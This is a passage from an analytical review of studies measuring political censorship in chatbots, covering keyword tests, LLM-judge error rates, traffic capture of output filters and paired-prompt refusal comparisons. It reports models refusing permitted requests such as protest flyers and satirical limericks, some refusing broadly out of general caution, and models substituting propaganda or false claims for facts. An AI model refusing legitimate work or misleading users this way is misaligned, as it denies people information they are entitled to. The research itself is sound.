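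The service refused 12 of the 646 questions outright, four with the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight with a blank reply. In another 72 cases, the reasoning contained keywords from the topic but the answer contained none. Counting only refusals would have given a rate of 1.9 percent, although about 13 percent of the questions apparently got no answer on the subject. Most of the 72 cases involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action, and none involved the environment or technology.

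This keyword test is better at detecting a change of subject than an omission. An answer about the architecture of Tiananmen Square passes because it repeats the word "Tiananmen", even if it leaves out the killings. The test also fails answers that cover a topic fully but use different words.

No answer to a control question lost all its keywords, but 20 questions are too few to prove much. If 11 percent of all answers lost all their keywords regardless of subject, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing no such loss in 20 answers. None of the control questions was about an ordinary subject in China, so they can't separate political sensitivity from a general weakness on Chinese topics.

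Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency," "government" and "data" appeared in many of V3's replies but not in R1's answers on the same topics.

The word most often missing, however, was the Chinese word for "comment" or "review." The list also included "suggestion" and "improve." People use these words when giving feedback on a draft. V3 had received only a long piece of reasoning, with no instruction, so it may have been reviewing the text instead of answering the question. V3 also has its own restrictions.

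The researchers then scored the similarity of each pair of replies. As printed, their formula gives a weight of zero to any word that appears in only one reply. Unless their software used a different version, the score leaves out the words that a deletion would remove.

Even a better comparison of the model's reasoning with its answer would not explain why the model answered as it did. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, this shows only that the model was able to produce it. Post-training may have taught the model to leave the fact out, or the model may have dropped it while condensing a long text. Even if the reasoning includes a motive for the omission, that motive may not be what produced the answer.

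The comparison can also miss censorship, as Qiu and colleagues' results on historical subjects show. About a quarter of these questions led to a refusal or an answer without keywords, yet R1's answers closely matched those V3 produced from R1's reasoning. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning may have drifted off the subject too. If so, a close match can make a heavily restricted subject look uncensored.

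### A list of facts and six scores

Before asking any questions, Yang and colleagues collected 200 photographs on subjects such as Xinjiang, Hong Kong and the 1989 protests, and listed the facts that a faithful description of each should contain. Nine models described every photograph three times in Chinese and three times in English, which gave 10,800 answers. In further tests, the researchers named 52 of the subjects in words, showed pictures of the same 52, and altered 14 images, which brought the total to 21,708 answers.

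An LLM judge gave each answer five of the following scores, and software measured its length. Three human experts also scored 200 of the answers. The last column shows how well the experts agreed with each other, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement).

| Score | What it records | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Whether the model declined to give any substantive answer | 0.97 |
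| Completeness | Whether the answer contains all the expected facts and no errors | 0.62 |
| Visual accuracy | Whether the description matches what is visible in the image | 0.60 |
| Official framing | Whether the answer advances the government's account | 0.39 |
| Language | Whether the answer is in the language of the question | 0.99 |
| Length | The number of characters | Not applicable |

Missing history is weak evidence of censorship by itself, because someone who asks for a description of a photograph may get only the visible details. Most answers (84.7 percent) failed on completeness, and the non-Chinese models failed slightly more often than the Chinese ones.

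Yang and colleagues therefore looked for a more suspicious kind of answer, one that describes the picture accurately, doesn't refuse and contains no official framing, but still leaves out expected facts. Chinese models gave such answers to 55.3 percent of sensitive images and 43.7 percent of less sensitive ones, compared with 41.3 and 40.7 percent for the other models. This suggests the Chinese models left out more when the subject was political. But a second judge found an increase of 7.7 points in the non-Chinese models too, so the evidence that this pattern is specific to Chinese models is modest.

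Official framing is easier to tell apart from ordinary brevity. In about three quarters of the framed answers, the model replaced a sensitive subject with a harmless one, as Qwen2-VL did with its parade. About half openly endorsed the government's position, and 15 percent deflected, for example by blaming foreign forces. Some answers did more than one of these. Under the judge's instructions, calling documented detention "vocational training" counts as framing, but neutrally reporting that a court convicted someone of subversion does not.

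The models used official framing in 5.9 percent of answers to English prompts and 16.0 percent of answers to Chinese prompts. Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese, at 3.4 percent compared with 4.9 percent in English. A researcher who counted only refusals would have concluded that the models were more open in Chinese.

Models also seem to use official framing more often when they recognize the subject. When Yang and colleagues named the 52 subjects in words, 36.5 percent of answers contained official framing, compared with 9.8 percent when they showed pictures of them. A silhouette could be enough to prompt it. Official framing appeared in 9 of 54 answers about the outline of a 1989 hunger-strike photograph, but in none about the outlines of a cat, a child and a formal portrait.

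### The shift from refusal to reframing

The table covers the four successive Qwen models that Yang and colleagues tested. The lengths are medians, excluding refusals, and don't count formatting or summaries.

| Model | Released | Refused | Official framing | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
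| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5 | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

The shift from refusals to official framing is a serious problem for studies that search for refusal phrases. Across all nine models, a detector that searches for these phrases found 73 percent of the refusals but only 4.6 percent of the answers with official framing. Yang and colleagues combined three simple detectors, including checks on length, and still missed more than 80 percent of the framed answers.

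A few answers contain both a refusal and official framing. Qwen3-VL refused to describe a picture of the banner that a protester hung from Beijing's Sitong Bridge in October 2022. It also called the banner illegal political propaganda and told the user to report such material to the authorities. A study that assigned each answer to only one category would miss either the refusal or the framing.

The oldest Alibaba model tested refused only 9 percent of requests, so replacing refusals with propaganda can explain at most 9 points of the 28-point rise in official framing. At least 19 points must come from requests that the oldest model had answered without official framing.

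Better recognition may account for part of the rise. A weak model that sees only tanks on a road can't reframe the event because it hasn't recognized it. Comparing the four models on subjects named in words would help separate the effect of recognition from that of a change in political training.

Longer answers may also have contributed. Qwen3.5 described a memorial rally for Tibetans accurately for about 900 characters, then called it separatist propaganda backed by foreign forces. An older model that stopped after 200 characters might never have reached the political part.

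Four models are also too few to establish a trend statistically. Two of the 24 possible orderings of four numbers rise or fall steadily, so a perfect trend would occur by chance 8.3 percent of the time. The size of the increase is more persuasive than its steadiness. A second judge also found a steady rise, to more than five times the starting rate.

The direction of the change fits the incentives in China's technical standard, which limits unnecessary refusals and penalizes answers that damage the national image. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), connects Chinese models to the Party's policy of guiding public opinion by shaping content. But Yang and colleagues have no evidence from inside Alibaba about why its models changed.

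### How much an LLM judge misses

People can't read 21,708 answers quickly, so the results depend heavily on the AI model used as a judge. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, scored all the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored them again as a check. The percentages above come from Claude's scores unless a second judge is named. Three experts, all native Chinese speakers, scored a sample of 200 answers, and Yang and colleagues treated their majority vote as correct.

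The counts for official framing in that sample follow from the error figures in the paper:

| | Majority of experts found framing | Majority found none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude found framing | 18 | 3 |
| Claude found none | 23 | 156 |

Claude agreed with the experts on 174 of the 200 answers, or 87 percent, but a judge that never reported any framing would have agreed with them on 159, or nearly 80 percent. When most answers belong to one category, overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a judge finds the rare cases.

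Precision and recall are more useful measures. Precision is the share of the judge's positive findings that are correct, here 18 of 21, or 0.86. Recall is the share of all framed answers that the judge finds, here 18 of 41, or 0.44. When Claude flagged an answer as framed, it was usually right, but it missed more than half of the framed answers.

If precision and recall were the same across the whole study, they could be used to estimate the true rate:

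true rate ≈ observed rate × precision / recall

Claude flagged official framing in 10.9 percent of all answers, or 109 in every 1,000. About 94 of those 109 flags would be correct. If those 94 are 44 percent of the answers with official framing, there are about 213 such answers in every 1,000, so the true rate would be about 21 percent.

This figure is only an illustration. The recall estimate comes from 41 answers and has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.30 to 0.59, so that uncertainty alone means the true rate could be anywhere from 16 to 31 percent. The same calculation with GPT-5.5, which found framing in 13.2 percent of answers with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.46, gives about 27 percent. The judge's error rates may also differ in the full set, because the 200 answers came from a stratified sample that the researchers chose to cover every model, language and type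 of test.

The experts often disagreed with each other as well. Any two of them agreed about official framing on 65 percent of answers. Gwet's AC1, the statistic in the earlier table, adjusts this figure for chance agreement. With chance agreement estimated at about 43 percent, AC1 is (0.65 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43), or 0.39. Fleiss' kappa, an older statistic, uses a higher estimate of chance agreement and gives only 0.19.

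On average, the experts found official framing in 31 percent of the 200 answers. A majority of experts found it in 20.5 percent, and Claude found it in 10.5 percent. More expert raters would make the majority vote more stable, but they wouldn't settle where description ends and framing begins. Yang and colleagues suggested that raters ask whether official state media would need to edit the answer. Raters can reasonably disagree about that, especially when an answer is accurate but uses a few official phrases.

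The experts agreed almost perfectly on refusals, so researchers can reliably measure this most visible form of censorship. Their measures of omissions and official framing, which users are less likely to notice, are much less reliable.

### Comparing Chinese models with others

A judge that misses half of the framed answers can still compare two groups fairly, provided it misses the same share in each. Yang and colleagues rely on this when they report the odds of framing instead of simple rates. If the judge finds 44 percent of the framed answers in each group, and framing is fairly rare, dividing one group's odds by the other's nearly cancels the errors.

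The expert sample suggests that this condition did not hold for the comparison between Chinese and other models. Claude missed 17 of 35 framed answers from the Chinese models but all six from the non-Chinese ones, so it probably exaggerated the difference between the two groups. By Claude's count, Chinese models used official framing 3.2 times as often as the others, compared with 1.6 times by both GPT-5.5's count and the experts' majority vote.

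Another weakness is that only two of the nine models are not Chinese. Those two would have the lowest rates by chance one time in 36, or 2.8 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues got the same value, 0.028, when they compared the groups using Claude's scores and treated each model as a single observation.

However, the researchers tested several hypotheses, which made it more likely that at least one result would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value rose to 0.11, above the usual limit of 0.05. The seven Chinese models in the study may well use more official framing than the other two, but the result is too weak to support a general claim about Chinese models.

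Yang and colleagues also compared how much each group of models changed its behavior with the subject of the photograph, a method called difference-in-differences. They classed 155 of the photographs as sensitive because their subjects have a record of being censored or suppressed by the state. The other 45, such as the standard portrait of Mao, are political but acceptable to the authorities. If the Chinese models were simply worse at describing photographs, the gap between the groups should be about the same for both kinds.

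| Answers with official framing | Sensitive images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 18.4% | 3.5% |
| Non-Chinese models | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 12.5 | 3.2 |

The gap was 12.5 points on sensitive images and 3.2 on the others. The 9.3-point difference is an estimate of how much of the extra framing is specific to sensitive subjects, and it remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. General weakness therefore probably does not explain all of the Chinese models' framing.

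This estimate also depends on the judge. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Claude tends to miss framing by non-Chinese models, which may have widened the gap on sensitive images, where most framing occurs.

Dividing the rates of official framing instead of subtracting them would reverse the result. The Chinese models used official framing about three times as often as the others on sensitive images, but nearly ten times as often on less sensitive ones. However, the non-Chinese models produced only two framed answers about the less sensitive images, far too few for a reliable ratio. Yang and colleagues were right to subtract, though the difference between two rates near zero is bound to be small.

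The method can't rule out censored training text as the cause, because such text would lack material on exactly the subjects that count as sensitive here. The comparison also can't show whether any regulation caused the difference.

### Tests of official narratives

CAISI's score for agreement with Communist Party talking points is an average over all its questions. If a question about Xinjiang comes with four talking points and the answer repeats one, that answer scores 25 percent.

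This method is good at detecting when a model repeats propaganda, but not when it refuses to answer or omits facts. A model that refused every question would presumably score zero and look uncensored, because refusals don't match any talking points. An answer that left out the main facts without repeating the official account could also score zero.

In its September 2025 test, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. The American models agreed with 2 to 3 percent of the misleading talking points, according to TechRepublic. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese. The gap in English therefore seems to be only a few points, too small for a user to notice in a handful of answers.

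The American government has a stake in these results. CAISI's announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates." The figures may still be right, but outside researchers would need the questions, the talking points and the answers to check them.

CAISI's latest results for this test are still those for Kimi K2 Thinking, which it published in December 2025 and updated in January 2026. Its later evaluations of Chinese models covered other subjects. Its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) gives results for capability and cost. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI wrote with Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking.

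Delay may be another reason for the gaps. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports on hundreds of questions that the testing company Vals AI put to Chinese, American and other models. Its scale runs from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). A model's country of origin does not reliably predict its answer to a particular question. For example, when asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and referred to extensive evidence from the United Nations, journalists and researchers.

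Vals AI counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with an official position or describes the government favorably from a Western liberal-democratic point of view. An accurate statement about falling poverty could raise a model's score under this definition. Yang and colleagues use a narrower definition, which doesn't count an answer that agrees with the government as official framing if it is faithful to the documented facts.

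The German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that 17 to 41 percent of the answers were balanced, depending on the model. The rest repeated official doctrine, deflected or refused. The percentage of balanced answers doesn't distinguish between these three, so a model that stopped refusing and started repeating the official account could keep the same score.

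## Capturing the traffic of working chatbots

An output filter sometimes deletes an answer that has already reached the user's computer. When that happens, researchers can save the original, so they don't need a second model or an LLM judge to estimate what is missing. Ablove and colleagues relied on this in a study of five Chinese services, which they presented at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. Their study is the closest chatbot equivalent of the older work on network traffic and chat apps.

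### Reading what the server sends

The team tested the public websites of Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, with web search switched on. Phone verification limited which services it could test. Many Chinese chatbots require users to enter a code sent to their phone, and some accept only mainland numbers.

Three experts on Chinese information controls helped write 80 questions that might trigger censorship. Each question had English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese versions, making 240 in total. The researchers asked every service all 240 five times between March 9 and 16, 2025, for 1,200 tests per service.

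For each question, a program controlling the browser opened a new chat, typed the text one character at a time with short pauses, sent it, and saved what appeared on the screen. If the service replied that it had received too many questions, the program tried again later. Kimi limited free questions so strictly that the program had to start a new browser session for every one.

The saved screens missed any text that appeared and then vanished, so the researchers also recorded the traffic between the browser and the server. Chatbot websites encrypt this traffic, but a browser has to decrypt an answer to display it. The researchers were using their own browser, so they could save a readable copy. The method doesn't give anyone access to other people's conversations.

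Chatbots send their answers in small pieces. For example, Qwen answered a question about the Opium Wars by sending "The Opium" in one message and "Wars were" in the next. The researchers joined the pieces and compared the result with the text on the screen. Every service formats its messages differently, so they had to work out five formats.

### Finding the stage of a block

When the researchers asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the server sent a complete and accurate answer that named Xi Jinping, but the screen ended up showing "Content security warning: output text data may contain inappropriate content!" A researcher who saw only the screen would have known that Qwen blocked the question, but not that the model had answered it correctly.

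The answer contained no criticism, so the filter may have reacted to Xi's name alone. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, found something similar while testing models on company annual reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five financial questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi.

To determine the stage of a block, Ablove and colleagues looked at what had arrived before the service stopped.

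| Stage | What arrives from the server | Services that block there |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An error or stock message, with no search results and no answer | All five |
| Before search results | The planned search terms, then nothing more | Baidu-Chat |
| After search results | Links to web pages, then an error or stock message | Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Kimi |
| Output | Part or all of an answer, which the page then replaces or hides | All five |

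Qwen's error messages contain the word "input" or "output," which makes it easy to tell which one was blocked. DeepSeek and Kimi send a code that names a content filter. On DeepSeek's screen, an input block can look just like a refusal written by the model, but in the traffic the model's refusal arrives like any other answer, without the filter code.

Doubao sends no such code. The researchers recorded an input block when a stock sentence arrived all at once with a pop-up suggesting a new subject. In some of these cases the words "Completed thinking" came first, so the model may already have produced something. Traffic shows only what leaves the server, so if a company generates an answer, checks it internally and then sends just an error, the result looks like an input block.

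The evidence for output blocks on Baidu-Chat is weaker still. The full answer arrives, but the page displays only the beginning, sometimes just a word or two, with no error code. Ablove and colleagues rule out a slow browser because the same questions were affected repeatedly, but only 13 questions had their answers cut off in all five runs. The page might also shorten some answers for reasons unrelated to politics. Harmless control questions would have shown how often this happens, but the paper reports none.

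In their conference talk, Ablove and colleagues showed one of these answers, about the Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent political campaign of 1966 to 1976. The screen displayed a single sentence about China moving from traditional to modern culture, but the traffic contained several more paragraphs, including a description of how Mao consolidated his power. Even this longer text did not mention the people who were killed or persecuted. Capturing the traffic recovers what a filter removed, but the recovered answer may still have serious omissions.

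### How much each service blocked

The language columns in this table are out of 80 questions, and the total is out of 240. The last column counts every blocked test, so one question can contribute up to five.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Questions blocked at least once | Blocked tests in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | 504 |
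| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | 384 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | 230 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | About 223 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | At most 70 |

Baidu-Chat blocked 78 percent of the questions at least once, but only 42 percent of the tests. People are likely to quote the first figure, which makes the service look more restrictive than it would to someone who asked each question once. The 78 percent figure also depends on doubtful cases, since 396 of the 504 blocks were answers that the page cut short.

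DeepSeek blocked 26 more questions than Qwen, but the two services had almost the same number of blocked tests. Qwen usually blocked a question every time or not at all, while DeepSeek blocked many questions in only some of the runs. The 26-question gap is also too small to establish which service is more restrictive, since it is only about one and a half standard errors if a service's results for the three versions of a question tend to match.

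The paper's DeepSeek figures are also hard to reconcile. Its percentages imply 143 output blocks, although the paper once gives 143 as the number of input blocks. A separate breakdown by whether the service searched the web implies more than 200 output blocks if every test produced a usable result. Either many DeepSeek tests failed or one of the figures is wrong.

Some services seemed more likely to block an answer after searching the web. DeepSeek answered only 22 percent of the time after completing a search, compared with 88 percent when it skipped the search. Kimi's figures were 67 and 91 percent. The filters may have reacted to the search results, but the services determined when to search and may have searched more often for sensitive questions. Asking the same questions with search switched on and off would help separate these explanations.

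When a chatbot blocks a question after searching, it hides links that have already reached the user's computer. Kimi blocked 30 questions at this stage, in 121 tests, and it returned an average of 27 links per question. The sites that the five services linked to most often included Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, which the Great Firewall blocks. Baidu-Chat and Doubao also favored their own companies' sites. About 22 percent of Doubao's results came from Toutiao, ByteDance's news platform. Favoring these sites could narrow the information in an answer even without a filter, though the motive may be commercial.

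### Input filters repeat and output filters vary

Qwen's input filter blocked 33 questions in all five runs, which accounts for all 165 of its input blocks. The input filters of DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao were just as consistent. Baidu-Chat had only one input block, but the chatbot stopped 10 other questions before returning search results, in 38 of the 50 tests of those questions.

All four of the regular filters blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both Chinese scripts. They also blocked "What does 'May 35th' mean?", which uses a term Chinese internet users write for June 4, the date of the killings, to avoid keyword filters. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each blocked the same questions in both scripts but a largely different set in English. In English, Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty, but it usually answered both in full in Chinese. The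 companies may keep separate rules for each language, but the researchers couldn't see the rules.

Output blocks were much less regular, and only 29 of 349 questions (8 percent) had their answers blocked in all five runs. (The paper's counts for individual services add up to 32 rather than 29, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) The total of 349 is larger than the list of 240 because it counts a question once for each service that blocked it. On average, the output filters blocked answers to these questions in a little over two of the five runs.

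An output filter with fixed rules could still give varying results, because it checks a new answer in each run, while an input filter checks the same question every time. If only some of the answers contained a forbidden phrase, the filter would block only those. The most regular output blocks fit this explanation. DeepSeek blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four runs in each language, and almost any correct answer to that question contains Xi's name.

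Testing whether a filter is consistent requires sending it identical text several times. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, did this almost by accident while using the API of Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, for a guessing game that required sending the model up to 1,024 paragraphs from Wikipedia. Moonshot's filter let two requests through, then rejected ten later requests in a row with the same text. The filter may have handled these prompts differently because they were far longer than an ordinary question. Still, five blocks out of five in March 2025 don't guarantee that an input filter will always give the same result.

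### Websites, APIs and downloaded models

A traffic study shows what users of the website receive, which Pan and Xu's API study does not. Traffic can also show whether the model had written an answer before the refusal appeared, and what that answer contained.

APIs can have filters too. Spörer put 2,967 financial questions to the model Kimi K2.6, and Moonshot's own API rejected 20 of them as "high risk." Six of the 20 were about Nintendo, whose annual report contained nothing politically sensitive. The same model answered all 20 when they were sent through a third-party service. A refusal rate can therefore reflect the API as much as the model, and a study that uses a third-party service may miss the company's filter.

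Researchers who use APIs also need to keep error messages. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned errors on sensitive questions about Taiwan, which the researchers interpret as a filter rejecting the questions before they reached the model. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that several Qwen models returned too many errors through an API to be usable. If filters caused those errors, discarding them as technical failures would remove the most heavily censored questions from the results.

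To avoid Alibaba's filters, *R1dacted* (2025) ran QwQ-32B, another of the company's models, locally and gave it 10,030 questions that DeepSeek's R1 had censored. QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13. The model's official website was much stricter, though the paper gives no refusal rate for it. Most of the refusals that users of the website saw therefore probably came from something Alibaba had added to the service. Liu and colleagues point out that such additions affect only people who use the company's own service, unlike restrictions in the model's parameters.

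### Refusals that a filter count leaves out

Ablove and colleagues count only blocks that something outside the model appears to have caused. If the model writes "I can't answer this question," the response arrives normally, so they count the test as unblocked. The paper lists 57 of these trained refusals: 36 from DeepSeek, 11 from Doubao, 8 from Kimi and 2 from Qwen. The researchers call these observations anecdotal, so the numbers are a poor basis for ranking the services.

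The trained refusals varied from run to run. Questions that drew at least one did so in three runs out of five on average, and no question drew one every time. For example, DeepSeek sometimes refused to explain what happened during the Great Leap Forward and sometimes answered. This gives some support to the researchers' view that companies add filters because training alone is unreliable. But the sample leaves out every question that an input filter blocked, and the model might have refused some of those consistently.

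The count also leaves out official framing. The researchers asked Qwen in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, China's foreign minister until July 2023, had been dismissed. In one run, Qwen replied that he had not been dismissed and had left in a normal rotation of officials. In the other four, it said he had been dismissed and mentioned reports of an extramarital affair. No filter blocked the false answer, so all five runs count as open access to information.

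Doubao's low total is therefore weak evidence that it is the most open of the five services. It blocked only 14 questions, but Zhang's smaller test found that it gave a flattering account of Xi Jinping and refused to explain why he was consolidating power. A company whose model reliably avoids a subject has less need for a filter. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* examined nine open-weight models and found that they gave slanted answers, which a filter count would miss, far more often than they refused.

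This design is best for establishing that particular filters exist and where they act. To compare services overall, researchers would also need to score the answers that get past the filters. They can do this with the traffic records, which contain the full text of those answers and many of the hidden ones.

### Tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan

Ablove and colleagues ran their main tests from the United States, so the blocks they found affect people well outside China. Before those tests, from February 19 to 24, 2025, they tried the services on public Wi-Fi in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked questions at the input stage consistently across the three places. Baidu-Chat blocked 14 questions before returning search results in all three, compared with 10 in the main tests in March. The service may have changed between the two rounds.

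The tests from the three places mostly reached the same servers, which makes the agreement between their results less impressive. Kimi and Baidu-Chat each used the same server address everywhere, and DeepSeek used the same two addresses. The paper also does not break down output blocks by country, and these made up most of the blocks on Baidu-Chat and Kimi.

What a chatbot censors may depend more on the phone number used to register the account than on the user's location. WeChat applied its filter according to the registration number, even after the user had left China. If a chatbot does the same, a researcher could test it from a dozen countries and never see the version that mainland users get. To check, the researcher would have to compare accounts registered with mainland and foreign numbers.

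### Accounts, data collection and risk

Such a comparison could endanger the owner of the mainland account. Chinese phone numbers are tied to identity cards, so a company could connect every test question to a named person. Pan and Xu also mention that services may suspend accounts after repeated blocked questions. A volunteer in China who ran the full list five times would leave a record of 1,200 politically sensitive questions on each service. Running the tests from abroad with that person's phone number would not remove the risk.

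The traffic also showed that Kimi, Baidu-Chat, Doubao and Qwen sent usage data directly to servers in China. Doubao's data included the user's country, the user's internet address and a conversation identifier. Baidu-Chat sent the full text of questions to a server in China as part of its check for automated users. DeepSeek and Kimi sent usage data to addresses associated with a ByteDance subsidiary, so more than one company may learn about a test. The location of the main server is a poor guide to where usage data goes. DeepSeek's chat connection, for example, ended at Cloudflare, an American company that relays traffic for other websites.

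Ablove and colleagues limited the danger by using only laboratory computers, connected to their university's network or to public Wi-Fi. To avoid burdening the companies' servers, they also ran the list of just over 240 requests no more than once a day on each service. These precautions are sensible, but tests from abroad don't show how the same services treat a user in Shanghai.

The team released the recorded traffic and saved screens, so other researchers can check how it classified each block without sending the chatbots more questions. This is particularly useful for services that change quickly. During the study, Baidu-Chat began offering DeepSeek's models, and Qwen, previously available only through Alibaba's business site, opened to the public. The companies could also start checking answers before sending them, in which case this method would no longer recover the deleted text.

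## Changing only the country or the kind of request

A recording of a blocked answer shows where a service stopped it, but not what in the question caused the block. If a chatbot refuses to write a flyer for a protest in Beijing, it may be protecting the Chinese government from criticism, or it may refuse to write any protest flyer. Asking for the same flyer for a protest in Ottawa helps show which explanation is right.

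Paired prompts differ in only one detail, such as the country named. A model that is merely cautious should refuse both requests in a pair about equally often. If a model refuses 80 percent of requests about Beijing and 10 percent of those about Ottawa, general caution accounts for only about 10 points, and the change of city must explain the rest. Both requests go to the same model, so size and training are held constant, whereas Pan and Xu had to compare models that differed in both. King, Pan and Roberts applied similar reasoning when they submitted social media posts that varied in subject and opinion.

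The comparison is uninformative for a model that refuses nearly everything, because it will refuse both requests and look even-handed. Protesting is also far more dangerous in Beijing than in Ottawa, so a model may answer the two requests differently because it has learned about that danger.

### Seven requests about ten jurisdictions

In March 2026 the Oversight Board gave ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI seven kinds of request about a leader or institution. Two asked for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for yes-or-no opinions on whether the leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to protest against them. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against the leader or institution and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

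The requests covered five jurisdictions that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Each jurisdiction had four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government as a whole. Making every request five times should have produced 14,000 answers, but technical failures reduced the total to 13,524.

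| Kind of request | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyers and limericks | 14% | 34% |
| Opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Material about violence | 94% | 92% |

The models refused so many of the violent requests that there was little room for a difference between permissive and restrictive jurisdictions to appear. Grok 4 Fast, which refused fewer than most, refused 61 percent of violent requests about permissive jurisdictions and 89 percent of those about restrictive ones.

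The 20-point gap for flyers and limericks is unlikely to be an accident of which jurisdictions the researchers picked. Four restrictive jurisdictions had the highest refusal rates, Taiwan came fifth, and the remaining restrictive one was sixth. Only two of the 252 ways to divide ten jurisdictions into two groups of five would give a split at least this clean. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) gives the rate for China as 45 percent.

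The Oversight Board also ran a regression that allows for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets. It estimates that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1. The interval is wide partly because there were only ten jurisdictions. The overall refusal rates of 14 and 34 percent give a lower odds ratio, about 3.2, because they average over models with very different refusal rates, including some that refused nothing.

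### Which models produced the gap

These are the refusal rates for flyers and limericks that the Oversight Board reports for eight of the models.

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | 26 |
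| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, must have refused often whichever jurisdiction the request was about. If all ten models received about the same number of requests, the overall averages imply that these two together refused roughly 45 percent of requests about permissive jurisdictions and 66 percent of those about restrictive ones.

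GPT-5.2 is an example of general caution. It refused nearly a quarter of the requests, and a researcher who asked only about China could have mistaken this for deference to Beijing. Llama 4 Maverick refused slightly more requests about restrictive jurisdictions than GPT-5.2 did, but none about permissive ones.

An American model had the largest gap in the table, and the two DeepSeek models were close to Llama and Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer's home country doesn't explain these results. A jurisdiction's speech laws don't fully explain them either. Llama refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and all five against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, but it wrote all five against President Erdogan of Turkey and four of the five against the Saudi crown prince. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote every flyer against Erdogan.

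Taiwan is an exception in the other direction. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan but only 7.5 percent of those about the other permissive jurisdictions, even though Taiwan protects political speech. The model may have reacted to the dispute with Beijing, which has nothing to do with Taiwanese law. (The Oversight Board's table on Taiwan seems to have mixed up some of its row labels. It gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25 percent for Taiwan, while the text says that this model refused nothing. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 agree with the text.)

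Most models refused flyers more often than limericks. Flyers, unlike most limericks, help bring people together, so this resembles the pattern that King, Pan and Roberts found in deleted posts. But the two requests also differ in length, tone and purpose. Liu and colleagues ran a more careful test of the effect of organizing.

### Counting refusals and reading opinions

To sort the answers, people at the Oversight Board labeled 1,090 of them by hand. The researchers used these to build seven automated classifiers, one for each kind of request, and checked them on 390 other answers that two people had each labeled independently. The classifiers identified 201 of the 206 refusals and wrongly marked 5 of the 184 other answers as refusals, for an accuracy of 97 percent. So few errors could not produce a 20-point gap unless they were concentrated in one group of jurisdictions, and the researchers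 found no such pattern.

The classifiers defined refusal broadly. They counted a flyer that praised its target, which might be official framing, and an opinion that gave both sides without a final yes or no, which might be deflection. The 41 percent refusal rate for opinions therefore includes many polite, informative answers, especially from the Claude models, which Anthropic says it trains to be politically even-handed.

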